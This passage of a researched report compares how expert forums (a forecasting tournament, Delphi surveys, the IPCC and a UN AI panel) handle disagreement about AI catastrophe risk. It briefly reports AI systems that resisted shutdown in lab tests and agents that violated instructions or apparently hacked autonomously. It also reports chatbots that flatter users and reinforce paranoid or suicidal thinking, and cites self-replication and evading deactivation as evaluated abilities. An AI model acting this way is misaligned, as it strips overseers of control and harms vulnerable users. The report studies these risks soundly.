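The value of information is the average of this over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. The researchers divide it by what the person would learn from an oracle who knew whether the catastrophe would happen. In the example, the concerned person would learn about 4% as much from the crux as from the oracle. The figure is about 9% for the sceptic, whose forecast would rise seventeenfold if the crux occurred. The value of discrimination is the expected reduction in the distance between two people's forecasts once they know the answer. The researchers measure that distance by applying the formula in both directions and adding the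 results. The invented crux removes about 22% of the disagreement.

### What would change their minds by 2030

The best real crux should reduce disagreement much less. It was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer should remove about 5% of the disagreement, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

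The table shows median forecasts for this crux and six others. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated each median separately, so the forecasts in a row may not match those of any one person.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's forecast of catastrophe: if it happens / if not | Sceptics' forecast of catastrophe: if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
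| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI that has sought power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
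| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

A positive finding by METR would make the median sceptic ten times as worried, but would hardly change the concerned group's median. Some concerned participants would see it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the abilities in time. As in the invented example, most of the expected convergence comes from the case in which METR finds nothing and the concerned group becomes slightly less worried.

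The five questions each group found most informative did not overlap. Concerned participants mostly wanted to know about progress on alignment, while sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems that actually seek power. Research that answers one side's questions may therefore not change the other side's views. Some popular topics, including faster economic growth in the United States, were uninformative to the median person in either group. The groups disagreed widely about whether the American government would require testing, but neither thought they would learn much about the risk from the answer.

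So different expectations for 2030 explain only a small part of the disagreement, at least when people consider one event at a time. Several events together might explain more, but the researchers did not ask about combinations. There is also a mathematical limit on how much sceptics can expect to change their minds, since someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. There may also be better cruxes. In a parallel project reported in *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to develop 75 questions.

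It is unclear how well people can predict their own reactions. Concerned participants forecast the chance of catastrophe if AI caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. Their median forecast was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. They also expected new AI policies to change their forecasts little, yet the main reason they gave for lowering their forecasts during the project was attention from policymakers. The ranking of most cruxes is also uncertain, because each group had only eleven people.

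### Closer forecasts over a thousand years

Rosenberg and colleagues found more support for their third explanation, that the groups disagree about the longer term. Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics thought that people would still be needed for some important tasks, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to use powerful AI widely.

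The researchers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and very low human well-being.

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole period, the concerned group put the chance of a bad outcome at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. These estimates are much closer than 20% and 0.12%, partly because they cover a broader set of outcomes and partly because they cover a longer period, and the sceptics see most of the danger after 2100. The exact figures deserve little weight, since nobody has shown any skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead, and the sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40%, not 30%, because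 medians need not sum to the overall median.

The timing of the danger matters for who should bear the cost of safety. A person who expects it in the next two decades has reason to ask today's developers to slow down. A person who expects it in the 23rd century can reasonably prefer to wait until people understand the problem better, and leave the cost to later generations. These two people can disagree about what burdens to impose now even if they agree on the total risk.

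The definition of catastrophe explains less of the disagreement. When the researchers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median answer was 32% among the concerned experts and 1% among the sceptics. The sceptics' low estimates were therefore not only due to expecting a few people to survive in remote places.

### Different starting points

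The fourth explanation was that the disagreement goes beyond AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. Sceptics applied the term to the claim that a species which has survived for hundreds of thousands of years would die out within decades. Concerned participants thought it more extraordinary to claim that people would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent, given that the arrival of humans wiped out many large mammals.

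One concerned participant described how these starting points affect the arithmetic. A sceptic who lists five independent steps that lead to extinction, and gives each a 50% probability, gets about a 3% chance of extinction. A concerned person who lists five things that have to go right for humanity to survive, with the same probabilities, gets about a 3% chance of survival. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and more evidence about a single step would not settle which list to start from.

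The groups also trusted different people. The most informative question for the concerned group was whether well-known alignment researchers would become less worried. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered it would not have changed their forecasts at all. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more than deference, because participants probably assumed that if people whose reasoning they trust had changed their minds, there must be good evidence. In a forum, then, who presents a finding can matter as much as the finding itself.

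The researchers inferred these differences in outlook from what participants wrote, and did not test them. Readers of the institute's summary suggested instead that concerned people rely on long theoretical arguments because their position requires them, and might not do so on other subjects. A sceptic can point out that AI has never destroyed a civilisation, while anyone who predicts that it will needs a theory. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is evidence against the argument about AI. That is a fair point, but superforecasters earned their records on questions that typically closed within months.

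*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, raises a more basic doubt about expressing such views as single probabilities. Imagine a die with a star on one face, and perhaps on three others that you have not seen. If someone asks how confident you are of rolling a star, 1/6 is a reasonable answer. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might say 4/6. CSET argues that our uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance of this kind, and that a pair of numbers would describe it better. Some of the gap between 0.12% and 20% may come from participants treating their ignorance differently, but probably not most of it, because they had two months to explain their numbers to each other.

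### What has happened since

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's near-term questions. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports an overall draw between experts and superforecasters. On AI, however, both groups had underestimated progress, superforecasters more so, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Language models did much better than expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters had given the AI advances that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

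This weakens the sceptics' case where it depends on slow progress. It is weaker evidence about whether advanced AI would want to harm people or could kill everyone, because someone who correctly predicts how fast AI advances can still be wrong about its dangers.

The mathematics question in the table shows the same pattern. The sceptics thought AI was twice as likely to solve one of the famous problems by 2030 as the concerned group did. But neither group expected such a solution to change their minds much, and the concerned group's median risk estimate was slightly lower if it happened.

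The break-in at Hugging Face that alarmed Amodei is more relevant. Autonomous hacking counts as power-seeking under the question about disabling an AI that seeks power, so the break-in may qualify if the agents acted on their own and OpenAI then tried to disable the system. The METR crux requires more, because an evaluator would have to conclude that models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation. A break-in that did minimal damage does not establish all three, but it should make a sceptic less confident that such a finding has only a 1% chance by 2030.

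The 2023 project ended too soon to record whether participants changed their minds as they had predicted. A continuing panel could record this, and in November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched one with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. They answer new questions about once a month.

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. That same month, its writers published a joint article in the magazine Asterisk with Kapoor and Narayanan, who are in the opposing camp. The article lists what the two camps already agreed on, including that alignment is unsolved, that companies should be more transparent, and that truly general AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. It does not try to settle how fast AI will advance. Such a list takes far less effort than eight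 weeks of forecasting and is more useful to a legislator, but it leaves out how much delay would be worth its cost, which is where the two camps differ most.

### What a forum can deliver when nobody converges

One product of the debate is a clear record of the disagreement. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that both groups might be wrong, but that people can now at least say where they stand relative to them. The record can also keep a forum from wasting effort. Before the project, someone hoping to persuade the other side might have spent years collecting evidence on economic growth.

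People who disagree about probabilities can still agree on priorities. Hadshar reports that the tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats to humanity. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share, although their forecasts of extinction differed about eightfold. Several sceptics in the 2023 project also thought that a 1% risk was far too high. This is encouraging, but the money was imaginary and nobody had to give up anything of their own, so people who agree on funding AI safety might still disagree about whether a company should delay a product.

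For larger sacrifices, a forum could make use of the disagreement. Suppose developers promise to pause for six months if evaluators find the dangerous ability from the invented example, and the pause would cost $100 billion. The sceptic sees a 2% chance that they will find it, so he expects the promise to cost $2 billion. The concerned person sees a 25% chance, so she expects it to cost $25 billion, but she thinks the pause would come exactly when people needed it. Both can support the promise without changing their minds. The concerned person may still object that by the time evaluators find the ability, a pause could be too late.

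The promise would also depend on a test that both sides accept, and the METR question shows how hard that is to write. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong complained that one version of the requirements would take a team of human engineers, while the others were much easier. A sceptic in the project objected that a model might have all three abilities "in a very weak" form. The choice of judges matters too. Rosenberg and colleagues let experts chosen by the concerned group decide one question, whether someone had found a solution to alignment, and the median sceptic would have ignored the verdict. They planned to settle any ambiguity in another question, about regulation, with a panel of forecasters, half of them recommended by each side. Developers and their critics would have to agree on the judges and the wording before anyone ran the test, because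 afterwards those who had to pay would prefer the strictest reading.

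## Anonymous expert panels that rank risks and assign responsibility

The 2023 debate took 22 people eight weeks and dealt with a single question, but governments and companies face many AI risks at once and have to decide which to tackle first and who should do it. In a Delphi study, researchers use questionnaires to collect expert judgments on a long list of risks. The experts answer anonymously in several rounds, read one another's reasons between rounds and may then revise their answers. In the debate, who endorsed a finding strongly influenced how participants reacted to it, and anonymity removes that influence.

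### How a Delphi study works

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, invented the Delphi method in the early 1950s. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) states that its aim is to obtain the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires.

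Suppose twenty experts estimate the chance that criminals will use AI to black out a large city within five years. Each answers alone and gives reasons. The organiser then sends everyone the median answer, 10%, and the range covering the middle half of the answers, 4% to 20%. One expert said 60%, so the organiser invites her to defend or reconsider her answer. She writes that many electricity companies run software nobody has updated for years. The others read this without knowing who wrote it, and some raise their estimates. After another round or two, the organiser reports a statistic such as the median as the group's answer.

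Answering alone first keeps people from settling on whatever the first speaker said, and from leaving the thinking to others. Anonymity stops a famous or forceful member from dominating, and lets people change their minds, or contradict their employers, without embarrassment. Repeated rounds let people correct a misread question or use a fact that only one of them knew. According to *BARD* (2020), a paper on a method for group reasoning, most changes happen in the second round and few studies go beyond the third. The review *Forecasting* (2020) points out that extra rounds take time and that more people drop out.

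Some evidence suggests that the method improves accuracy. In the experiments that Dalkey (1969) reported in *The Delphi Method*, students estimated figures from an almanac, and talking face to face made their group estimates less accurate more often than not. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reviewed later studies and found that Delphi groups did better than a simple pooling of individual answers in twelve studies and worse in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one. The review found no consistent evidence that they beat other structured methods. The students' estimates could be checked against the almanac, but nobody can yet check estimates of how much harm AI will do by 2030.

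Experts' answers usually move closer together from round to round, as Dalkey (1968) found in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, but they can do so without becoming more accurate. An expert whose answer is far from the rest of the panel's has to write a defence if she keeps it, and can avoid that work by moving closer to the group. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, concluded that the conventional Delphi method was unreliable and had not been scientifically validated. A summary of his *DELPHI CRITIQUE* attributes much of the apparent consensus to group suggestion, and adds that experts' answers were usually indistinguishable from laypeople's. Readers therefore need to see how far a panel's answers moved, and why, to tell whether its members were persuaded or worn down.

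*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes a Delphi panel for grading the documents in which AI companies explain how they will manage severe risks. Experts would grade each criterion in a survey, read anonymous summaries of the others' reasons, discuss them in a workshop and then revise their grades. They would lose some anonymity in the workshop, but they could question each other, which is hard to do by questionnaire.

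### Ranking 24 risks

The largest Delphi study of AI risk, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. The core team worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, and an Australian bank paid for the study. It covered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI pursuing its own goals. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and November they saw anonymous comments and charts of everyone's ratings, and could change their own ratings.

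For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make practical, cost-effective efforts. The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for six risks.

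| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | between 5% and 10% |

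Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average of at least 10%. With mitigation, five were still above 10%: the three at the top of the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by average severity on a scale from 1 to 5, and the top five were nearly tied, with scores between 3.44 and 3.49. The intervals in the table also overlap heavily. Readers can reasonably conclude that the panel considered cyberattacks a very serious risk, but not that it considered them worse than concentrated power.

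The list also mixes causes with harms. One item, competitive dynamics, is a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calls it a risk that creates other risks. If a developer skipped safety tests to beat a rival and criminals then used its model to black out a city, the blackout could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and governance failure. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) therefore warns against adding the probabilities together.

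Experts handled this overlap in different ways. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads directly to other harms, such as unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency a low score because its consequences belonged under other headings. Both approaches are sensible, but an average of the two is hard to interpret. The ranking is also of limited use for diagnosing causes, since it does not show how one risk leads to another.

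### What counted as a catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues described the five levels for ten kinds of harm. Catastrophe could mean, among other things, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, a global collapse of democracy, or a total surveillance state. These are very different events. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 but killed fewer than 2,000 people. Two experts who both gave cyberattacks a 20% chance of catastrophe may have been thinking of different harms, one of expensive fraud and the other of a pandemic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and that the thresholds may not be equivalent.

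The financial threshold for a catastrophic outcome also caused problems. It was originally $10 billion, but people who tested the survey objected that some risks already cost more than that each year. The researchers raised it to $100 billion but left the upper limit of the level below, "severe", at $10 billion. One expert asked which level to choose for a loss between the two. In comments on cyberattacks, fraud and false information, one or more participants cited a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion, a fifth of the published figure, and argued that losses had already passed it. Anyone who applied that threshold would have given far too high a probability.

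It is also unclear how much of a harm AI has to cause for it to count. One expert gave the example of a statistical estimate of kidney function that works badly for some patients, who then miss out on transplants and die waiting. If those patients would otherwise have had no test, it is debatable how many of the deaths the estimate caused. A reader of Slattery's forum post *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026) similarly asked how different the probabilities would be if they covered every source of risk and not just AI. If they would hardly differ, people may be associating AI with dangers that would exist without it. The study has no scenario without AI, so its data don't show how much they would differ.

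### Who is exposed and who is responsible

For each risk, experts also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable seven kinds of actor were to it and how responsible they were for addressing it.

The experts rated users of AI and "affected stakeholders", people affected by AI decisions whether or not they use AI themselves, as the most vulnerable, with medians of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Affected stakeholders had median responsibility ratings of only 2 or 3 for most risks. Developers of general-purpose models and governance bodies, such as governments, regulators and standards organisations, had median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5. The developers' median vulnerability ratings were usually 3 or 4.

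Infrastructure providers, which supply computing power or data, usually received a 2 for vulnerability. Saeri and colleagues describe these providers' responsibility as comparatively low, but elsewhere list them among those with moderate to high responsibility for many risks. The category is awkward because it combines companies that rent out computers, which can cut off a dangerous customer, with companies that sell data, which usually cannot.

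MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls the difference between those exposed to harm and those held responsible a "responsibility gap". Other industries have this gap too. In aviation, passengers die in crashes that manufacturers and regulators are supposed to prevent, but mandatory standards and liability give manufacturers strong reasons to make planes safe. Similar rules for AI are weak or missing, so the commercial race still discourages caution. Governments might correct this, but developers under competitive pressure have a motive to lobby for weaker rules, so developers and governments, the two groups that experts held most responsible, could fail together.

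For these ratings, Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as at least 90% of experts being within one point of the median and a majority choosing the median itself. The paper gives the required majority as more than 60% in one place and more than 50% in another. Under the stricter rule, a panel would reach consensus that developers are "highly responsible" (4) if 61% chose 4, 12% chose 5, 20% considered developers only moderately responsible (3) and the remaining 7% chose lower ratings.

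Experts agreed most about the extremes. They reached consensus on 81% of the vulnerability questions with a median of 5, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. Part of this difference may come from the consensus rule, because a median of 5, the top of the scale, means at least half the experts chose 5, which nearly meets the majority requirement. When the median is 3, answers can spread in both directions, so far fewer experts may have chosen 3.

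### Three questions in one rating

Saeri and colleagues divided responsibility into three parts: obligation (how far an actor should take the lead on a risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources to address the risk), and causal influence (how far it causes or contributes to the harm). Each expert had to combine all three into a single number, with no instructions on how to weigh them.

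Identical overall ratings can hide different problems. Suppose an expert rates a regulator 5 for obligation, 3 for capability and 1 for causal influence, because it has a duty to act but did nothing to create the danger. She rates a cloud company 1 for obligation and 4 for each of the other two. If she weighs all three equally, both actors get a 3, but the regulator needs money and engineers before it can do its duty, while the cloud company needs somebody to give it a duty.

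The merged rating can also make people appear to disagree when they may not. One expert rated governance bodies "minimally responsible" for AI fraud, reasoning that we do not hold judges responsible for crimes. Another thought these bodies had more responsibility than private companies, because protecting the public ultimately falls to them. Both experts could support a law requiring companies to prevent fraud, with a regulator to enforce it.

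In other comments, experts disagreed over who should act. One compared a general-purpose model to a knife and argued that holding manufacturers responsible for stabbings would lead them to sell blunt knives. Another thought that firms that replace workers with chatbots should take care of those workers, but that chatbot developers have no such duty, just as solar panel makers owe nothing to unemployed coal miners. A third placed the duty on cloud companies because they decide which safety tools to offer and at what price.

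Saeri and colleagues think that better evidence could settle much of the disagreement about vulnerability, but that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values. They are probably right about the knife and the solar panels. Another round of anonymous comments can clarify a dispute over values but is unlikely to end it.

### How representative the panel is

The researchers invited 826 people whom they had found or other participants had recommended, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research, so the panel had expertise. But people who worry about AI may have been more willing to spend hours answering questions about its risks, and the requirements don't correct for that. Nine participants worked at leading AI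 companies. Of those who gave their region, 79% lived in Europe or North America and two lived in Africa.

Experts also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters per risk varied, from 34 for environmental harm to as many as 163. This restriction makes each estimate better informed, but specialists may overestimate the importance of their own subject. The ranking also compares the judgments of partly different groups. If environmental experts are more pessimistic than fraud experts, environmental harm moves up the list even if it is no worse.

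As a rough check on the severity results, a separate question let all the experts choose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, appearing on 26.8% of the lists, followed by power centralisation on 23.5%, which fits the severity results quite well. But overreliance on AI came eighth among the concerns and twentieth by severity. Even the most popular choice appeared on only about a quarter of the lists, so the panel was far from agreeing on priorities.

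### Averages, camps and forecasters

An average can describe a view that nobody holds. Suppose half of a panel gave the concerned group's median estimate from the 2023 debate, 20%, and the other half gave the sceptics' median, 0.12%. The panel's average would be 10.06%, just above the level that Saeri and colleagues use to identify the worst risks. The geometric mean of the odds, which Rosenberg and colleagues used to combine two people's probabilities, would give about 1.7%. A government could not learn from either figure that half the panel saw almost no danger.

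Saeri and colleagues report that their experts also differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks without a historical record, such as dangerous capabilities. The intervals in the table show how precisely the study estimated the average, not how much the experts disagreed. A large enough panel can have quite a narrow interval even if it is split into two opposed camps.

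Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 much lower, between 0.01% and 0.35%. But their threshold was about 800 million deaths, which is less likely than the million deaths or $100 billion in losses that Saeri and colleagues used. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, and cite a question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That comparison is also poor, because the question's threshold for deaths is a thousand times lower than theirs. Even a tenfold difference, such as between 2% and 20%, matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend.

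So the tournaments do not refute the panel, but the probabilities are too uncertain to treat as measurements. Neil Thompson, who leads the MIT group, said in the MIT Sloan press release that nuclear power or aviation would treat such risks as intolerable. Those industries can estimate many failure rates from long experience. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out that estimates for new kinds of catastrophe depend on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. They recommend that people from different groups deliberate on where to set the limit. Saeri and colleagues treat 10% as a convenient level for comparing risks, and warn that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it.

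The paper also gives no figures for how much the ratings moved between rounds, which is where a Delphi study should be most informative. In the comments, one expert raised the vulnerability of schools from minimal to high after reading the others' reasons, and several people explained why they would not change their ratings. But individual comments cannot show whether the panel converged. The survey filled in people's earlier answers for them, which saved time but made it easy to leave a rating alone. Also, 58 of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds. If those who disagreed with the majority were more likely to leave, the remaining panel would look more united without anyone having changed their mind. The researchers have published their data, so others may be able to check.

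### From responsibility to payment

Most of these doubts apply less to the finding on developers, which held for nearly every risk and does not depend on whether the chance of catastrophe is 2% or 20%. A forum could reasonably start from the view that developers of general-purpose models should do a lot to prevent harm, but it would still not know how much they should pay.

The ratings do not show how to divide the cost of safety. Several actors can be "primarily responsible" at once, but their payments have to add up to the cost. Suppose protecting a country's electricity grid from AI-assisted attacks costs $1 billion. If developers and governance bodies both receive a 5, that does not mean each should pay $500 million, or that an electricity company with a 3 should pay three-fifths as much as a developer.

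Saeri and colleagues described pragmatic mitigations in one sentence to avoid steering the answers, and they acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different policies. One expert might have pictured better software updates, and another a licence for every large model. The experts therefore did not know what anyone would have to give up to achieve the fall from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities. One expert objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that the nuclear industry does not economise on security and the AI industry should not either. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask which measures would work, so developers could bear a large safety burden without making anyone much safer.

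Whoever is responsible may also pass the cost on. Developers can raise their prices, and governments raise most of their money from taxpayers, who are largely the same people the panel considered most exposed and least responsible. The solar panel example raises another difficulty, because an expert can believe that one party should lead and another should pay. A regulator may be the right body to organise the grid's protection even if AI companies should fund it.

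A later panel could ask narrower questions. Its organisers could describe one measure, estimate its cost and have each expert divide 100 points among the possible payers, much as Saeri and colleagues did for levels of harm. Experts could rate obligation, capability and causal influence separately, which would show whether they want developers to pay because developers caused the danger or because they can afford to. The organisers could also run a Policy Delphi, a variant described in *The Future of Space Activities and Preservation on Mars* (2023), which uses a deliberately mixed panel to bring out opposing views and does not push for consensus. The panel could include hospital managers, electricity customers and AI developers, who would argue anonymously about who should pay.

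## Scientific panels that report to governments

No government had asked for Saeri and colleagues' ranking, and none had to respond to it. In a scientific assessment, governments ask experts to review the published research on a problem, so that negotiators with different interests can at least work from the same account of its causes. The best-known body that does this is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded in 1988. The designers of its AI counterparts kept many of its rules but dropped the most famous one, line-by-line approval by governments.

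### How the climate panel agrees on a text

The IPCC reviews existing research and does none of its own. Its 195 member governments agree on the outline of each report, and governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau of scientists, elected by the governments, then chooses among the nominees, aiming to balance expertise, region and sex. Outside experts review the authors' first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors must consider every comment, and review editors check that they have. For the first volume of the sixth assessment, published in 2021, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 studies and dealt with over 78,000 comments.

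Authors also rate their confidence in each main finding, from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. Where they can estimate a probability, they use terms with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for at least 66%, "very likely" for at least 90% and "virtually certain" for at least 99%. This lets readers distinguish a finding based on decades of measurements from one based on a couple of models. If the literature supports competing explanations, authors have to describe them.

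Government delegates then meet to approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The scientists who wrote the underlying chapters attend and can reject wording that contradicts those chapters. So delegates can soften or cut a sentence, but they are not supposed to make it false. A government that still disagrees can ask to have its objection recorded.

This approval makes it awkward for a government to disown the science later. In 1995 Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a sentence attributing climate change to people, and delegates agreed on the phrase "discernible human influence". By 2021 every participating government accepted that human influence on warming was "unequivocal". Climate negotiators still argue bitterly about who should cut emissions, but they spend much less time on whether emissions cause warming.

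The procedure works less well when a sentence affects who should pay. At a meeting in Berlin in April 2014, delegates removed charts from a summary that grouped countries' emissions by national income. Some governments feared that others would use the charts to demand more from fast-growing economies. The economist Robert Stavins, who co-led the chapter on international cooperation, wrote that delegates accepted his part of the summary only after almost three-quarters of the text had been cut. The deleted material stayed in the full report, which governments accept without line-by-line review and which few ministers read.

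Approval also lengthens an already long process. IPCC assessments take six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, although the time allows an extensive review of drafts. An AI assessment that took that long and finished at the end of 2026 would have begun before ChatGPT existed.

### A UN panel that writes without government approval

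The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Its rules are in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel reviews existing research and writes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with shorter briefs on particular subjects when it sees a need. Its mandate excludes military AI. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Governments can question the panel's co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year, but they do not approve its text.

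States disagreed about this independence as they negotiated. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Under a May 2025 draft, a committee of 20 would have chosen the panel's members, with half of the committee elected from states' nominees and half picked by the UN Secretary-General, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The requirement that the panel's reports be non-prescriptive appeared in June, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. In the final version, the Secretary-General recommends all 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them.

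The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested a compromise between scientific independence and political legitimacy, in which an advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes. A government could then have recorded its disagreement without deleting any of the text. States did not adopt the idea, so they cannot weaken the report, but they also lack the commitment that comes from having approved it.

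The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025, but the United States demanded a recorded vote on the appointments the following February, calling the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly appointed the panel's members, two of them American, by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* reports that America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

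The members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. A comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release.

### What the panel thinks causes the risks

The central claim of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or control them, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The report gives several more specific causes in different chapters. The table lists six of them with the responses the panel mentions.

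| What produces the risk | How it leads to harm | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models | Governments mostly see the results that developers choose to share, so they cannot verify that a model is safe | Independent evaluators with deeper access |
| Companies and countries compete | Competition produces a "race to the bottom" on safety | Shared international standards |
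| AI agents act with little supervision | They can violate instructions, or cause losses when no identifiable person is in charge | Measurable requirements for human oversight; rules on liability and incident reports |
| Developers build chatbots to keep users engaged | The chatbots flatter users and can reinforce paranoid or suicidal thinking | Better tests of long conversations; legal incentives to build safer systems |
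| Developers publish the files that make up a model | Anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model | Safety tests before publication |
| A few companies and countries own most of the computing power | Other countries depend on systems they cannot inspect or adapt | Joint investment in computing power, data and skills |

The panel gives evidence for some of these causes. American sites hold 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and Chinese sites 15%, and private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. In laboratories, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel also reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla, which had been fixing 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser, fixed 423 in April 2026 with the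 help of such models. A criminal with the same model could have exploited those bugs, which is a reason both to restrict access to such models and to repair software quickly.

The panel does not rank the causes, explain how they affect each other, or give levels of confidence. It presents the share of computing power, which is a count, in much the same way as the danger from agents that break instructions, which is partly extrapolated from laboratory tests. A minister who could fund only one response would have to guess which finding is firmer.

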